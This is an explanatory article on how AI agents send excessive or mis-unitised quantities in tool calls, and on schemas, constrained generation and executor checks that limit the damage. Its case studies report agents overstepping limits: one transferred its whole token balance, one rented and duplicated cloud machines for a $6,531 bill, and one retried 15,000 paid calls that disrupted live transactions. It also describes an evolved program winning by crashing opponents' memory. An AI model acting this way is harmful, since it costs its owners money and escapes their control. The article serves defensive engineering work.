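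There appear to be no published results on how the newest frontier models handle units and amounts in tool calls. Ordinary tests of tool use may miss errors in either because, as tianpan.co points out, they tend to check that the model chose the right tool, satisfied the schema and finished the task. A refund of $4,200 instead of $42 can pass all three checks. The newest models are probably much better at arithmetic than the ones in these studies, but that doesn't help when the schema leaves out the unit.

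## What an excessive quantity does

The damage from a wrong number depends on what the software behind the tool does with it. A refund tool that receives 4200 instead of 42 refunds a hundred times too much money, with no further effect. Other tools multiply the number by a pack size and a price, or use it to set how much memory to reserve or how many machines to rent. An agent can also cause damage by sending a reasonable number thousands of times.

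### Adding up the effect

The total effect of a series of calls is the quantity in each call times the effect of one unit, added up over all the calls:

```
total effect = q₁e₁ + q₂e₂ + … + qₙeₙ
```

Here n is the number of calls that the executor carries out, q is the quantity in a call, and e is the effect of one unit, in dollars, eggs, bytes or seconds. The effect of one unit is often itself the product of other numbers. If the bakery's supplier sells eggs in trays of 30 at 30 cents an egg, each tray costs 30 × $0.30 = $9.

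Suppose the bakery needs 60 eggs, which is two trays:

| What the agent does | Calls | Trays per call | Eggs delivered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders correctly | 1 | 2 | 60 | $18 |
| Enters the number of eggs instead of trays | 1 | 60 | 1,800 | $540 |
| Repeats the correct order 30 times | 30 | 2 | 1,800 | $540 |
| Makes both mistakes | 30 | 60 | 54,000 | $16,200 |

The second and third rows have the same result, but each call in the third row is correct on its own. This could happen if the supplier's website accepted each order and then timed out, so the agent treated the order as failed and tried again.

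The effect of one unit can also change as the total grows. The bakery can use a few hundred spare eggs in cakes, but most of the 54,000 would spoil.

### The standard names for these faults

These faults are older than language-model agents. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered list of types of software and hardware flaws. Entry *CWE-1284* covers programs that expect a quantity but don't properly check it. The quantity can be a size, price, rate, length of time or number of operations.

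One of its examples is a shop that accepts a negative quantity and so pays the customer, like the bakery's order for minus 50 kg. Another is a program that creates a game board and rejects a height or width above 100 but doesn't check for negative values. Two large negative numbers multiply to a large positive one, so the program may try to reserve memory for an enormous board. A lower limit on each number fixes this. In a third example, the customer supplies the discount, and a discount above 100% makes the price negative. No check on the quantity would catch this, because the dangerous number is the effect per unit.

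MITRE's *CWE-770* covers programs that hand out a resource without limiting the quantity. It mentions a ticket website whose menu let people buy up to 10 tickets, although the software behind it accepted any number. Most customers would never have discovered this, but an agent writes its own arguments, so a limit that exists only in a menu or a tool's description may not restrain it.

The 30 correct egg orders would fall under CWE-770 but not CWE-1284, because each quantity is valid and only the total is excessive. Programs that scan code for flaws are unlikely to find this fault, because they cannot determine how many eggs the bakery needs. MITRE warns that such programs are unsuitable when the missing limit is a policy of the particular business, such as how many messages a forum user may post in a day.

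The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes lists of common security risks, includes a related category for language models called *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*. It describes applications that let users run a model excessively and without control, which can make a service unavailable or leave its owner with a ruinous bill. OWASP calls it "denial of wallet" when an attacker runs up the bill deliberately. Despite its name, the category does not cover a single order for fifty tonnes of flour, because placing the order takes hardly any computing.

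*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security firm Citadelo, reports that unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth in OWASP's 2026 list, the largest climb of any category. According to Citadelo, limiting the number of requests isn't enough because an agent can turn one request into many operations. The ranking doesn't measure how often such failures happen, since incident records account for 25% of its weight and a community vote counts for more.

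Individual cases can't show how often the failure happens either. News outlets report it when an agent gives a stranger a six-figure sum but not when it orders a duplicate bag of flour, and nobody has counted the calls that went right. The cases are useful for understanding how the failure works.

### A gift of 52 million tokens

In February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde $50,000 worth of SOL, the currency of the Solana network, and the goal of turning it into $1 million. Strangers created a token called LOBSTAR and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent began sending small amounts of the token to people who asked for help. On February 22, a user on X wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL for treatment. The agent tried to send him about $300 to $320 worth of LOBSTAR, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have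 Ever Laughed*, but it sent its entire holding of about 52 million tokens.

Solana's public records confirm the transfer, but its value depends on the price used. HodlFM, a cryptocurrency news site, valued the tokens at $441,788 at the time of the transfer. ForkLog and the agent itself both put them at about $250,000. The recipient sold them within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000. That is less than a tenth of a cent per token, compared with 0.84 cents in HodlFM's valuation, probably because there were too few buyers for so many tokens at the quoted price. Multiplying the 52 million tokens by the market price therefore overstates what the agent could have sold them for.

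Accounts of the cause also differ. According to SolanaFloor's summary of a retrospective by Pash, an earlier session crashed because a tool's name exceeded a character limit, and the crash prevented the agent from saving its working memory. The new session still had the agent's notes on disk, but no record that the agent already held a large number of tokens. The agent bought a small amount of LOBSTAR, checked its balance, mistook the 52 million tokens there for the new purchase, and sent them all. The software apparently had no limit on the size of a transfer.

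HodlFM reports a rival explanation from an X user called Branch. In this version, the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, and sent 1,000 times too many because of a mix-up over decimal places. Branch wrote that LOBSTAR has six decimal places and USDC has nine. USDC also has six, but SOL has nine, so confusing SOL's decimal places with LOBSTAR's would produce the factor of 1,000.

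Pash's explanation is more convincing because it accounts for the agent sending exactly what it had. Branch's version requires a coincidence, that 1,000 times the intended gift equaled the whole balance. The amounts don't match closely either. A thousandth of the tokens was worth about $442 at HodlFM's valuation and $250 at the agent's, while Branch put 4 SOL at $366.

In *The $450,000 Lesson No One Asked For*, Noelle (2026) combines the two explanations, writing that the memory loss led to a decimal error. Noelle also reports that the post-mortem ruled out deliberate prompt injection. The article appeared on the website of a company that sells controls for agents, and SolanaFloor's more detailed summary of the retrospective doesn't mention a decimal error.

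Some users suspected a publicity stunt, though HodlFM found no public confirmation of one. The suspicion is understandable, because the mistake drew a lot of attention to the token. People traded about $42 million worth of it within 24 hours, and SolanaFloor reports that fees and renewed interest had raised the value of the agent's wallet above $300,000 by the end of the weekend.

### Cartons of eggs and cups of water

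The investor's 72 unrequested eggs are a small example of how package size multiplies an order. Each carton holds 18 eggs, but the quantity field shows only an unremarkable 4, so someone glancing at the cart could easily miss the total.

The evidence for this case is a screenshot that the investor, Matt Smith, posted on X. Smith blamed a hallucination. Landymore quotes the agent's final explanation, that it had added the eggs "without any reason". That explanation doesn't settle the cause, because a model writes such explanations afterwards, from whatever text is still available to it, and this agent's first one was wrong.

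An order can also be enormous without costing much. In August 2025, BBC News reported on a video of a customer asking the automated ordering system at a Taco Bell drive-through for 18,000 cups of water. The order seemed to crash the system. If the water was free, as it often is, a spending limit would have let the order through, but at five seconds a cup, one employee would need 25 hours to fill them all. The video is evidence that the system mishandled the request, but not that the kitchen would have received the order.

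### Numbers that reserve memory or time

An excessive quantity can cause harm before anyone buys or sends anything. Bitcoin Optech (2024) discussed a fault in LND, a program for making bitcoin payments over the Lightning network. Each incoming message included a figure for how much memory LND would need to unpack it, and LND reserved that amount, up to 4 GB, without checking it. The protocol limits these messages to about 64 kilobytes, so a sender could make LND reserve more than 60,000 times as much memory as the largest legitimate message required. Several such messages in a row could cause serious problems for the receiving computer. The developers fixed the fault by making LND check the size before reserving the memory.

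An agent's tools can have similar arguments, such as the number of rows in a new spreadsheet or the number of seconds to wait. Suppose the bakery's agent wants to check for the mill's reply in 30 seconds, but writes 30000 because it assumes the field is in milliseconds. It will wait 8 hours and 20 minutes. The wait costs nothing directly, but the bakery may miss the deadline for the next day's flour.

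In an older case, a program benefited from choosing a huge number. Lehman, Clune and colleagues recount it in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs by repeatedly selecting and varying the most successful ones. In 1997, students in an artificial intelligence class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on an infinite board. One program was an evolved neural network that could output very large coordinates as moves. It evolved to place a piece extremely far away immediately, and it often won because the opposing programs expanded their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the game.

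If a program stores every square in a rectangle, the memory it needs grows quickly with distance. A move a million squares across and a million up requires 10^12 squares, or a terabyte at one byte each. A program that stored only the occupied squares would have needed one more entry. The selection process rewarded wins, and these moves produced them, so the network didn't need to represent its opponents' memory. An agent trained or scored on results could settle on extreme arguments in the same way, even if nobody had asked for them.

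### Small calls repeated many times

In May 2026, an agent assigned to scan DN42, a network hobbyists run to practice internet routing, spent $6,531.30 on Amazon's cloud service in about 24 hours. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agent rented five machines, each with 48 virtual processors and 192 GiB of memory. A server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. The agent planned to scan at 20 gigabits per second, with spare capacity in case a machine failed.

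The agent also deployed the same template again when it ran into errors during setup, creating duplicate machines and load balancers (which divide traffic among machines) each time. Cross attributes most of the bill to these duplicates, citing the operator's own account. Amazon's prices support this explanation. Spread over five machines for 24 hours, the bill comes to about $54 per machine per hour, but Amazon charges only a few dollars an hour for a machine of that size.

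Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894, but the operator still had to ask for donations from the DN42 community, which had received the unwanted traffic. Some members had tried to stop the agent by feeding it misleading and endless text. In Cross's account, the agent kept going despite this interference from strangers but stopped when the operator shut it down. These details do not support Cross's presentation of its persistence as resistance to being shut down. The account is also second-hand and identifies the operator only by a pseudonym.

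An agent that a financial company used to reconcile anomalies in its accounts ran up a larger bill, with no attacker involved. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, recounts the case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping or asking a person for help. It made more than 15,000 calls to paid services in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000.

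That is about $3.33 a call and more than four calls a second. None of the calls needed to contain a large number, and 15,000 was the number of times the agent tried. A checker that examined each call separately could have approved them all, while one that kept a running total could have stopped the loop early.

Mandiant based its report on what its staff and Google's threat analysts observed in the field, so it is more authoritative than a post on X. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) also gives the $50,000 figure, but its source is the same report. The company is unnamed, so outsiders can't check the details. Churchill argues that no amount of testing against attackers would have revealed the problem. That is probably right, but an ordinary test with a corrupted record might have revealed it.

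The agent could write directly to the company's billing databases, and its repeated attempts also disrupted live transactions. The $50,000 covers only the cloud charges, and Churchill gives no figure for the cost of the disruption.

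## What strict schemas guarantee and what they miss

The bakery's first schema accepts orders for minus 50 kg of flour, 50 tonnes of flour, or a deck oven. Its developer can rule out all three by changing a few lines.

### Tightening the bakery's schema

This stricter version covers three ingredients that the bakery buys by weight:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "item":     { "type": "string",  "enum": ["bread flour", "rye flour", "sugar"] },
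    "quantity": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 250 },
    "unit":     { "type": "string",  "enum": ["kg"] },
    "supplier": { "type": "string",  "enum": ["Northgate Mill"] }
  },
  "required": ["item", "quantity", "unit", "supplier"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Each keyword removes a particular failure and leaves a related one in place:

| Keyword | Rejects | Still accepts |
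|---|---|---|
| `type` (integer) | "fifty", or 12.5 | 5 instead of 50 |
| `minimum` | Minus 50 kg | 1 kg when the bakery needs 100 |
| `maximum` | Fifty tonnes | 250 kg when the bakery needs 25 |
| `enum` for the item | A deck oven, or "flour and sugar" as one item | Sugar instead of flour |
| `enum` for the unit | Sacks and grams | 2 kg when the model meant two sacks |
| `required` | An order with no quantity | A quantity that the model made up |
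| `additionalProperties` | A delivery date that the mill would ignore | Any mistake inside the four declared fields |

If the mill sold flour only in 25 kg sacks, the developer could add `"multipleOf": 25`, which leaves ten possible quantities. The schema would then also reject an order of 2 from an agent that meant two sacks. The keyword works best with whole numbers. A developer might use `"multipleOf": 0.01` for prices, but in ordinary floating-point arithmetic 19.99 divided by 0.01 gives 1998.9999999999998, so some validators reject that price.

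To let the agent order several things at once, the developer could replace the four fields with a list of order lines. Setting `"maxItems": 10` would then limit each call to ten lines, or 2,500 kg in total, but it would not limit the number of calls.

Eggs need their own unit and limit. The keyword `oneOf` takes several alternative schemas and accepts a call that fits exactly one of them. If one alternative allows flour and sugar up to 250 kg and another allows eggs up to 600 pieces, the schema rejects an order for 600 kg of flour because it fits neither.

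Since July 2026, MCP tools can also declare conditional rules. *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* (Caldeira, 2026) gives the example of a bank transfer that needs an approval code if it exceeds $10,000. Developers often left rules like this in a field's description, where a validator can't apply them. With the keywords `if` and `then`, the validator rejects a transfer over $10,000 that has no code, but it can't check whether anyone approved the transfer.

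### Blocking tokens while the model writes

A validator examines a finished call. Constrained generation applies the schema earlier, while the model is still writing. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, describe the usual method. Before each new token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A separate program, the completion engine, tests whether the text so far plus that token could still grow into a valid call. It sets the probability of every token that fails to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

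```
new probability = old probability / sum of the old probabilities of all permitted tokens
```

The same mechanism can enforce required fields. Maninger and colleagues' engine blocks the closing bracket of a parameter list until the model has written every required parameter.

Their engine works with regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of texts. A pattern can't compare two numbers, so a limit on a quantity has to become a rule about digits. This one matches the whole numbers from 1 to 250:

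```
[1-9][0-9]?|1[0-9][0-9]|2[0-4][0-9]|250
```

Square brackets stand for one digit from a range, the question mark makes the digit before it optional, and the bar means "or". The four alternatives cover 1 to 99, 100 to 199, 200 to 249, and 250. The pattern therefore matches 99 + 100 + 50 + 1 = 250 strings, none with a minus sign, decimal point or leading zero.

Suppose a model that writes one digit at a time has written 25. It gives a probability of 80% to the digit 1, which would make the number 251, 15% to the digit 0, and 5% to the comma that ends the number. The engine blocks the 1. The other two probabilities add up to 20%, so the 0 rises to 15/20, or 75%, and the comma to 5/20, or 25%. The agent will order 250 kg if the model picks the 0 and 25 kg if it picks the comma.

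Enforcing a maximum during generation can hide a model's mistake. Suppose the bakery needs 25 kg of flour, but the model has slipped two decimal places and is about to write 2500. The engine permits 250 but blocks the final 0 because any further digit would exceed the maximum, so the model has to end the number there. Without constrained generation, a validator would have received 2500 and reported the error. With it, the validator accepts 250, and the bakery gets ten times the flour it needs with no error message.

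Other numbers go wrong in different ways:

| The model was about to write | The call contains |
|---|---|
| 2500 | 250 |
| 300 | 30 |
| 50000 | 50 |
| −50 | Probably 50 |
| 0 | Some number from 1 to 250 |

The 50 in the third row would be correct by accident if the model had calculated the flour in grams and put the figure in a field for kilograms. The last two rows are worse, because the engine turns a return or an order of zero into a purchase. The results also depend on how the model tokenizes numbers. Some models write up to three digits as one token, so the engine would block 300 as a whole and the model might output 250 or 200 instead.

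This follows from how the method works, but nobody appears to have measured how often it happens with quantities. A model that has read the limit in the schema will usually stay below it. The file path that lost a character under llama.cpp's grammar shows that the general problem occurs in practice. A developer can avoid the problem for quantities by leaving numeric limits out of the constraint and checking them once the call is complete.

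### What each provider enforces

OpenAI introduced schema-constrained output in 2024. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, a new version of GPT-4o followed complex schemas 100% of the time, compared with less than 40% for an older GPT-4 model. Part of the gain came from training the newer model on such schemas. OpenAI's Ted Sanders, quoted by Willison, said the company did not make the feature the default because failures become "rarer but more catastrophic". A confused model, he said, can get stuck in a loop of technically valid output.

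Developers now turn the feature on for a tool by adding `"strict": true` to its definition. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes the same setting for Claude. The two companies differ most in how they treat numbers. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* lists `minimum`, `maximum` and `multipleOf` among the supported keywords, except for models that a customer has fine-tuned (trained further on its own data). Claude's constraints leave out numeric limits, as Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* notes. AWS gives a fuller list for Bedrock, its service for running other companies' models, including some older versions of Claude:

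| Keyword | OpenAI strict mode | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| `enum` | Supported | Supported |
| `minimum`, `maximum`, `multipleOf` | Supported, except on fine-tuned models | Not supported |
| `minItems` | Supported, except on fine-tuned models | Only 0 or 1 |
| `maxItems` | Supported, except on fine-tuned models | Not listed |
| `anyOf` | Supported below the top level | Supported |
| `oneOf` | Not listed | Not listed |
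| `additionalProperties` | Must be false | Must be false |

The last row requires a line that none of the thousands of MCP tool schemas in the November 2026 survey had at the top level.

Most of the helper functions in Anthropic's software libraries remove `minimum` and `maximum` from a JSON response schema before sending it, according to *Structured outputs*, and the Python helper then validates the response. The Java version rejects the schema instead. Removing the limits avoids the problem with 2500, because the model can write the excessive number and the validator can report it. For a tool call such as `buy`, the developer should run a validator too. A developer who still wants Claude's generation to respect a limit can list the permitted quantities in an `enum`, with the same hidden drawback as before.

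It is less clear how Google's service handles unsupported schema keywords for its Gemini models. dottxt, a company that makes constrained-generation software, reports that Gemini silently ignores them. Ignoring `maximum` would be dangerous, because the developer would believe a limit was in force. But the service doesn't ignore every unsupported keyword, since it refused all 80 requests that Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz sent to Gemini models with a schema that used `oneOf`. A developer who relies on a limit in Gemini can test it by asking for a quantity above it.

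OpenAI's strict mode also refused all 80 `oneOf` requests, though the default mode accepted them. The bakery's developer could instead use `anyOf`, which accepts a call that fits at least one alternative. No order is for both flour and eggs, so the two keywords would accept the same calls. OpenAI doesn't allow `anyOf` at the top level, so the alternatives would have to go inside a field such as "order". Tool authors will probably run into such refusals more often now that MCP allows the whole JSON Schema vocabulary, because OpenAI and Bedrock each support only a subset of it.

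In return, OpenAI's strict mode makes calls complete, because developers must list every field as required. In the same study, models in default mode often left out optional fields, but no call in strict mode lacked a field. Complete calls remove the disagreements over default values.

A model required to fill every field may invent a value, as in the case of the baker who typed only "we're low on eggs". OpenAI warns that a model will try to fit the schema even when the input is unrelated to it, which can lead to made-up values. Its documentation suggests letting a field be `null` (JSON's word for no value) where a developer would otherwise make it optional. The bakery's developer could do this for the quantity and have the tool ask the baker for a number whenever it receives `null`.

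Even in strict mode, the output may not match the schema if the model refuses the request for safety reasons or reaches its length limit partway through. A gateway can also alter the call afterwards, because strict mode covers only what the provider generates.

### Valid calls with wrong values

Maninger and colleagues measured how much constrained generation improves both the form and the content of a call. They gave two dozen open models 395 tasks involving four web services, including Slack and Google Calendar. Each task required a line of JavaScript that would send the right request. The constraints came from each service's published specification. They limited the model first to real operations, then to the addresses that go with the chosen operation, and finally to the parameters that the address accepts.

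The constraints guarantee that no request contains an invented address, method or parameter, and none did. The share of correct requests rose from 13% to 28% on average, and from 26% to 57% when the researchers supplied the address and left only the parameters to the model. Still, 72% of the constrained answers in the first test and 43% in the second were wrong. Some didn't run, and others were valid requests for the wrong thing. The models were old by late 2026, and current ones would do far better.

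Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, sorted the errors that 18 open models made on 750 tool-calling problems without such constraints. For 13 of the models, the largest class was an argument of the right type with the wrong value. A strict schema could block syntax errors, wrong types, missing arguments and invented names, which the last column adds together:

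| Model | Correct | Wrong value | Unnecessary call | Errors of form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| watt-tool-70B | 91.2% | 4.1% | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 89.5% | 4.8% | 0.7% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.8% | 5.5% | 0.9% | 4.8% |
| Phi-4 | 85.6% | 3.2% | 0.5% | 10.7% |

For the best model, watt-tool-70B, a strict schema could therefore prevent about half of the errors. Accuracy would reach 95.6% only if every repaired call also had the right values, and a model that can't write "fifty" may still choose the wrong number. Phi-4 would gain more, since nearly half of its errors were text that the parser couldn't read. A tighter schema with numeric limits and lists of allowed values would also reject some wrong values, but the benchmark's results don't show how many.

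Yeats and colleagues tested a way to catch wrong values without using the schema. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to recognize incorrect calls. It did better than chance on all kinds of error, including kinds it wasn't trained on. But when set to catch 90% of the bad calls from a 70-billion-parameter model, it also flagged about 34% of the good ones. If 100 of 1,000 calls were wrong, the probe would catch 90 of them and raise about 306 false alarms. That is too many for a person to review, though it might be acceptable if the flags only triggered a second automatic check. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models don't have.

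*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 580 office and customer-service scenarios. Missing calls, which no schema can catch, accounted for 36% to 57% of failures, depending on the model, and invalid or missing parameters for 5% to 17%.

### Error messages and second attempts

After a validator rejects a call, the agent's chance of correcting it depends partly on the error message. Caldeira built two versions of a bank-transfer tool and sent each a transfer of $12,500 without the approval code. One returned only "transfer rejected", so the agent couldn't tell whether a field was missing or the account lacked funds, and it stopped. The other named the missing field, and the agent found the code in the user's request, added it and completed the transfer. Caldeira left the code out deliberately as a demonstration, so the result doesn't show how often agents succeed at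 such repairs. Caldeira recommends limiting the number of retries, refusing to resend identical arguments, and using different messages for faulty arguments and for refusals on business grounds.

If the error message gives the maximum quantity as 250, the model may send 250, which is the same wrong order that constrained generation would have produced, or split the 2,500 kg into ten valid orders. The rejected call still leaves a record that a person can investigate. The developer can also send any call that breaks a limit to the owner instead of letting the model retry.

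In *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model practices on simulated tools before it uses real ones. Fixed rules check each call against the schema, and a second language model looks for values that fit the schema but not the tool's description. If a tool expects a stock symbol, for example, "Apple Inc." is valid text, but the right value is AAPL. In a test, the rules caught every error of form. The second model caught only 63% to 71% of the errors of meaning, depending on the model used, but it never rejected a correct argument.

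The whole system raised GPT-4o's score on a standard tool-use benchmark from 76.9% to 84.6%. Removing the argument check lowered accuracy by only 1.5%. More of the gain probably came from the other feedback, which includes simulated results and a judgment on whether the agent has finished its task.

Naik and colleagues ran three model-based checks before each tool call. One looked for faulty arguments, another for calls the agent had skipped, and the third for irrelevant or repeated calls. The agent received the combined feedback and could revise its plan twice before the system blocked the call and alerted a person. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the checks fixed 30 of 151 failed scenarios and caused 2 of 429 successful ones to fail, raising the success rate from 74.0% to 78.8%. The results don't isolate the effect of the argument check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the scenarios, ran the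 checks and judged the results, which may have favored the system, although its judgments matched those of people in 56 of 60 sampled cases.

Retries assume that a model which sees an error will do something else. For small models, that assumption can fail badly. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters and compared the probability of a faulty call before and after the model had seen it fail:

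```
gain = log P(call, before the failure) − log P(same call, after the failure)
```

The gain, which would be positive if the error message helped, was negative for every model. It was about −1.03 per token, so the odds of writing each token of the failed call again rose by a factor of 2.8. When Gumaan compared four fixed options, the average probability of the failed call rose from 6% to 54%. When the models always chose their most likely token, they produced the exact failed call in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it.

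The main cause was the text of the failed call. Agent software normally keeps this text in the conversation, and language models tend to copy what they have already seen. Gumaan estimates that it accounted for 83% of the effect, based on a comparison with a reply that reported neither success nor failure. Telling the model not to repeat the call didn't help. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because it returned the model to the situation that had produced the mistake.

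Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect and all of the exact repeats. For the bakery, the software would drop the JSON and record that an order failed because its quantity exceeded the limit. Gumaan's largest model is tiny by current standards, so the results may not carry over to frontier models. But the repair takes little effort and makes sense for anyone who runs a small model on their own computer.

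### Whether strict formats harm reasoning

Some developers avoid constrained generation because they fear it makes models less intelligent. Some research supports this worry. Gumaan cites work by Tam and colleagues (2024) on how format constraints impair free-form reasoning, and a paper by Li and colleagues (2026), separate from *QuoteBench*, which found that such constraints can stop a model from calling tools at all. A plausible explanation is that blocking a model's most likely token forces it to continue from text it was unlikely to write, which may make its later output worse.

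Maninger and colleagues found that constraints raised the share of correct answers for every model on their 395 main tasks. Several models had produced no working code on the full task because they couldn't continue the given line in valid JavaScript. Constraints let them produce working code about as often as the others. But among the models that could already write working code, the share of answers that ran fell with constraints, from 92% to 81% on the full task and from 98% to 85% when they supplied the address in the prompt. The researchers suggest that the constraints distorted the models' probabilities.

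On a smaller set of 28 tasks from real software projects, average correctness still rose, but 6 of 23 models did worse on the full task and 3 did worse with the address supplied. Most losses were moderate, but the smallest Qwen model lost 82% of its correct answers. With so few tasks, one or two answers can make a model look better or worse. The constraints also allowed only one style of request, which may have hurt models that tend to use another.

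For tool calls, the gains seem to outweigh the harm, and much of the harm is avoidable. Most current models can reason in ordinary text before they write a call, and the schema need only constrain the call itself. If a model has to reason inside the schema, the order of the fields matters, because OpenAI's models fill them in the order the schema lists them. One of OpenAI's examples, a mathematics tutor, has a field for the steps before the field for the answer. The bakery's developer could likewise put a text field called "calculation" before "quantity", so that the model converts the sacks to kilograms before it writes the quantity.

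## Units and limits that the executor enforces

The bakery's stricter schema avoids unit errors by allowing only orders in kilograms from one mill. If the bakery starts buying from suppliers that sell in pounds or tonnes, an order for 250 could be in any of the three units. Each order then has to include its unit all the way to the executor, and the executor has to apply its own limits, whatever the model wrote.

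### Keeping the unit next to the number

The easiest method is to put the unit in the argument's name, using `quantity_kg` instead of `quantity`. A post on tianpan.co argues that this works better than a description, which may be thousands of tokens back, because the model has to write the name immediately before the number. The post also recommends `timeout_ms` and `discount_percent`, since a 15% discount could be entered as either 0.15 or 15 in a field called `discount`. It gives no supporting measurements, but renaming a field takes almost no work.

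A name can hold only one unit. An agent that deals with several needs an object that contains both the number and the unit:

```json
"quantity": { "value": 250, "unit": "lb" }
```

The agent can now copy "250 lb" from a price list, and ordinary code converts it. Keeping the number and unit together also makes it harder for a program to lose the unit.

Money can work the same way, for example as `{"amount_minor": 4200, "currency": "USD"}`, where the amount is in the currency's smallest unit. The executor then needs to know how many decimal places each currency has. *Currency codes*, from the payment company Datatrans, lists none for the yen, two for the dollar and three for the Kuwaiti dinar. It also lists none for the Icelandic króna, but Stripe's *Supported currencies* keeps two for compatibility with older software. An amount of 500 would therefore charge 5 krónur through Stripe and 500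 krónur through Datatrans, so the executor should use the table of whichever company handles the payment.

Even a standard for agent payments can be unclear about units. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a user signs a mandate that states what an agent may spend. AP2's *Payment Mandate* gives payments in minor units, so 27999 means $279.99. It also defines the maximum for one payment in minor units, but its example is 100.50. The budget field has no stated unit, and its example is 1000.00. A developer who read that budget as cents would stop the agent after $10. One who read a maximum of 20000 cents as dollars would allow a payment of up to 100 times the amount the user approved.

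### Types that check the arithmetic

Some programming languages can check units in the executor's own code. In F#, a language from Microsoft, the bakery's developer could write:

```fsharp
[<Measure>] type kg
[<Measure>] type lb

let toKg (x: decimal<lb>) : decimal<kg> = x * 0.45359237m<kg/lb>
```

The compiler checks types and works out the units of each calculation. It accepts this function because pounds multiplied by kilograms per pound give kilograms. It would reject a program that added pounds to kilograms. F#'s *Units of Measure* gives a similar example, in which adding square meters to seconds is a type error.

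*Avoiding Silly Mistakes with F# Unit of Measure* shows how tracking units exposes a wrong formula. A programmer converting a yearly income from dollars to pounds sterling multiplies by an exchange rate of 1.45 dollars per pound instead of dividing. The result, 218,080, looks like a reasonable income, but F# reports its unit as dollars squared per pound per year.

F# checks these units at compile time and erases them before the program runs, so the program can't use them to tell whether an incoming 250 was in pounds. The code that reads the call has to attach the right unit, using the "unit" field. The types also don't limit size, so 250,000 kg passes the type check.

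### The order of checks

With a value and a unit in hand, the executor can check the amount in four steps:

1. Parse the number exactly, as a decimal or a whole number of small units.
2. Convert it to the base unit, which for the bakery's flour is the kilogram. Reject any unit that isn't in the conversion table.
3. Reject infinity, NaN, zero and negative amounts.
4. Compare the result with the limit.

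Here is how three orders fare against a limit of 250 kg:

| Order | In kilograms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 250 lb | 113.398 | Accept |
| 250 kg | 250 | Accept |
| 250 t | 250,000 | Reject |

A program that compared the numbers before converting them would accept all three. The executor must also order the amount it checked. If 250 lb passes as 113.4 kg but goes to a mill that reads the 250 as kilograms, the mill will receive an order for more than twice the amount that was checked.

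Exact parsing matters most near a limit. In floating-point arithmetic, three orders of 0.1 kg of yeast add up to 0.30000000000000004 kg, which exceeds a limit of 0.3 kg. The third step comes after the conversion because converting can produce infinity. For example, 1e308 is a finite floating-point number, but converting 1e308 tonnes to kilograms multiplies it by 1,000, which overflows.

The check for negative amounts has to cover budgets as well as orders. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a library that lets one agent hand part of its budget to another. An early version accepted negative shares, so an agent with $100 that handed over minus $50 would have ended up with $150. Version 0.0.4 fixed this.

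Some conversions depend on the item. A sack might hold 25 kg of flour or 10 kg of seeds, so the executor needs a table of pack sizes for each supplier. It should reject the order if the table has no entry for the item, because any guess could bring back the original error.

### What a limit can depend on

A limit on a single number is the easiest to write, but it covers only some of the ways an order can be excessive:

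| Kind of limit | Example for the bakery | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, for each call | At most 250 kg of flour | 250 kg when the bakery needs 25 |
| Dependent on context | At most what fits in the storeroom | Errors in the stock records |
| On quantity times price | At most $200 for each order | Large amounts of something cheap |
| On a running total | At most $500 a day | One wrong order for $400 |

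If the storeroom can hold 400 kg of flour and contains 180 kg, with 50 kg already on order, the executor should accept at most 170 kg, even though the fixed limit allows 250 kg. AWS puts checks like this in the code that runs just before the tool, because a schema can't check anything outside the call. For refunds, tianpan.co suggests a limit equal to the original charge. That blocks a $4,200 refund on a $42 purchase, even in a shop whose expensive goods might often lead to refunds that large. It doesn't block every confusion of cents and dollars, since a customer owed $5 on a $500 purchase could still receive $500.

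Checking the total cost of an order, quantity times price, catches an agent that orders 60 trays of eggs instead of 60 eggs, because the trays cost $540. The executor should take the price from the supplier's catalogue, because a model that gets the quantity wrong may also get the price wrong.

None of the first three limits restricts the number of calls. An agent with a cap of $100 per call can still spend $100,000 by making 1,000 calls. A limit of $500 on total daily spending would stop it after the fifth call.

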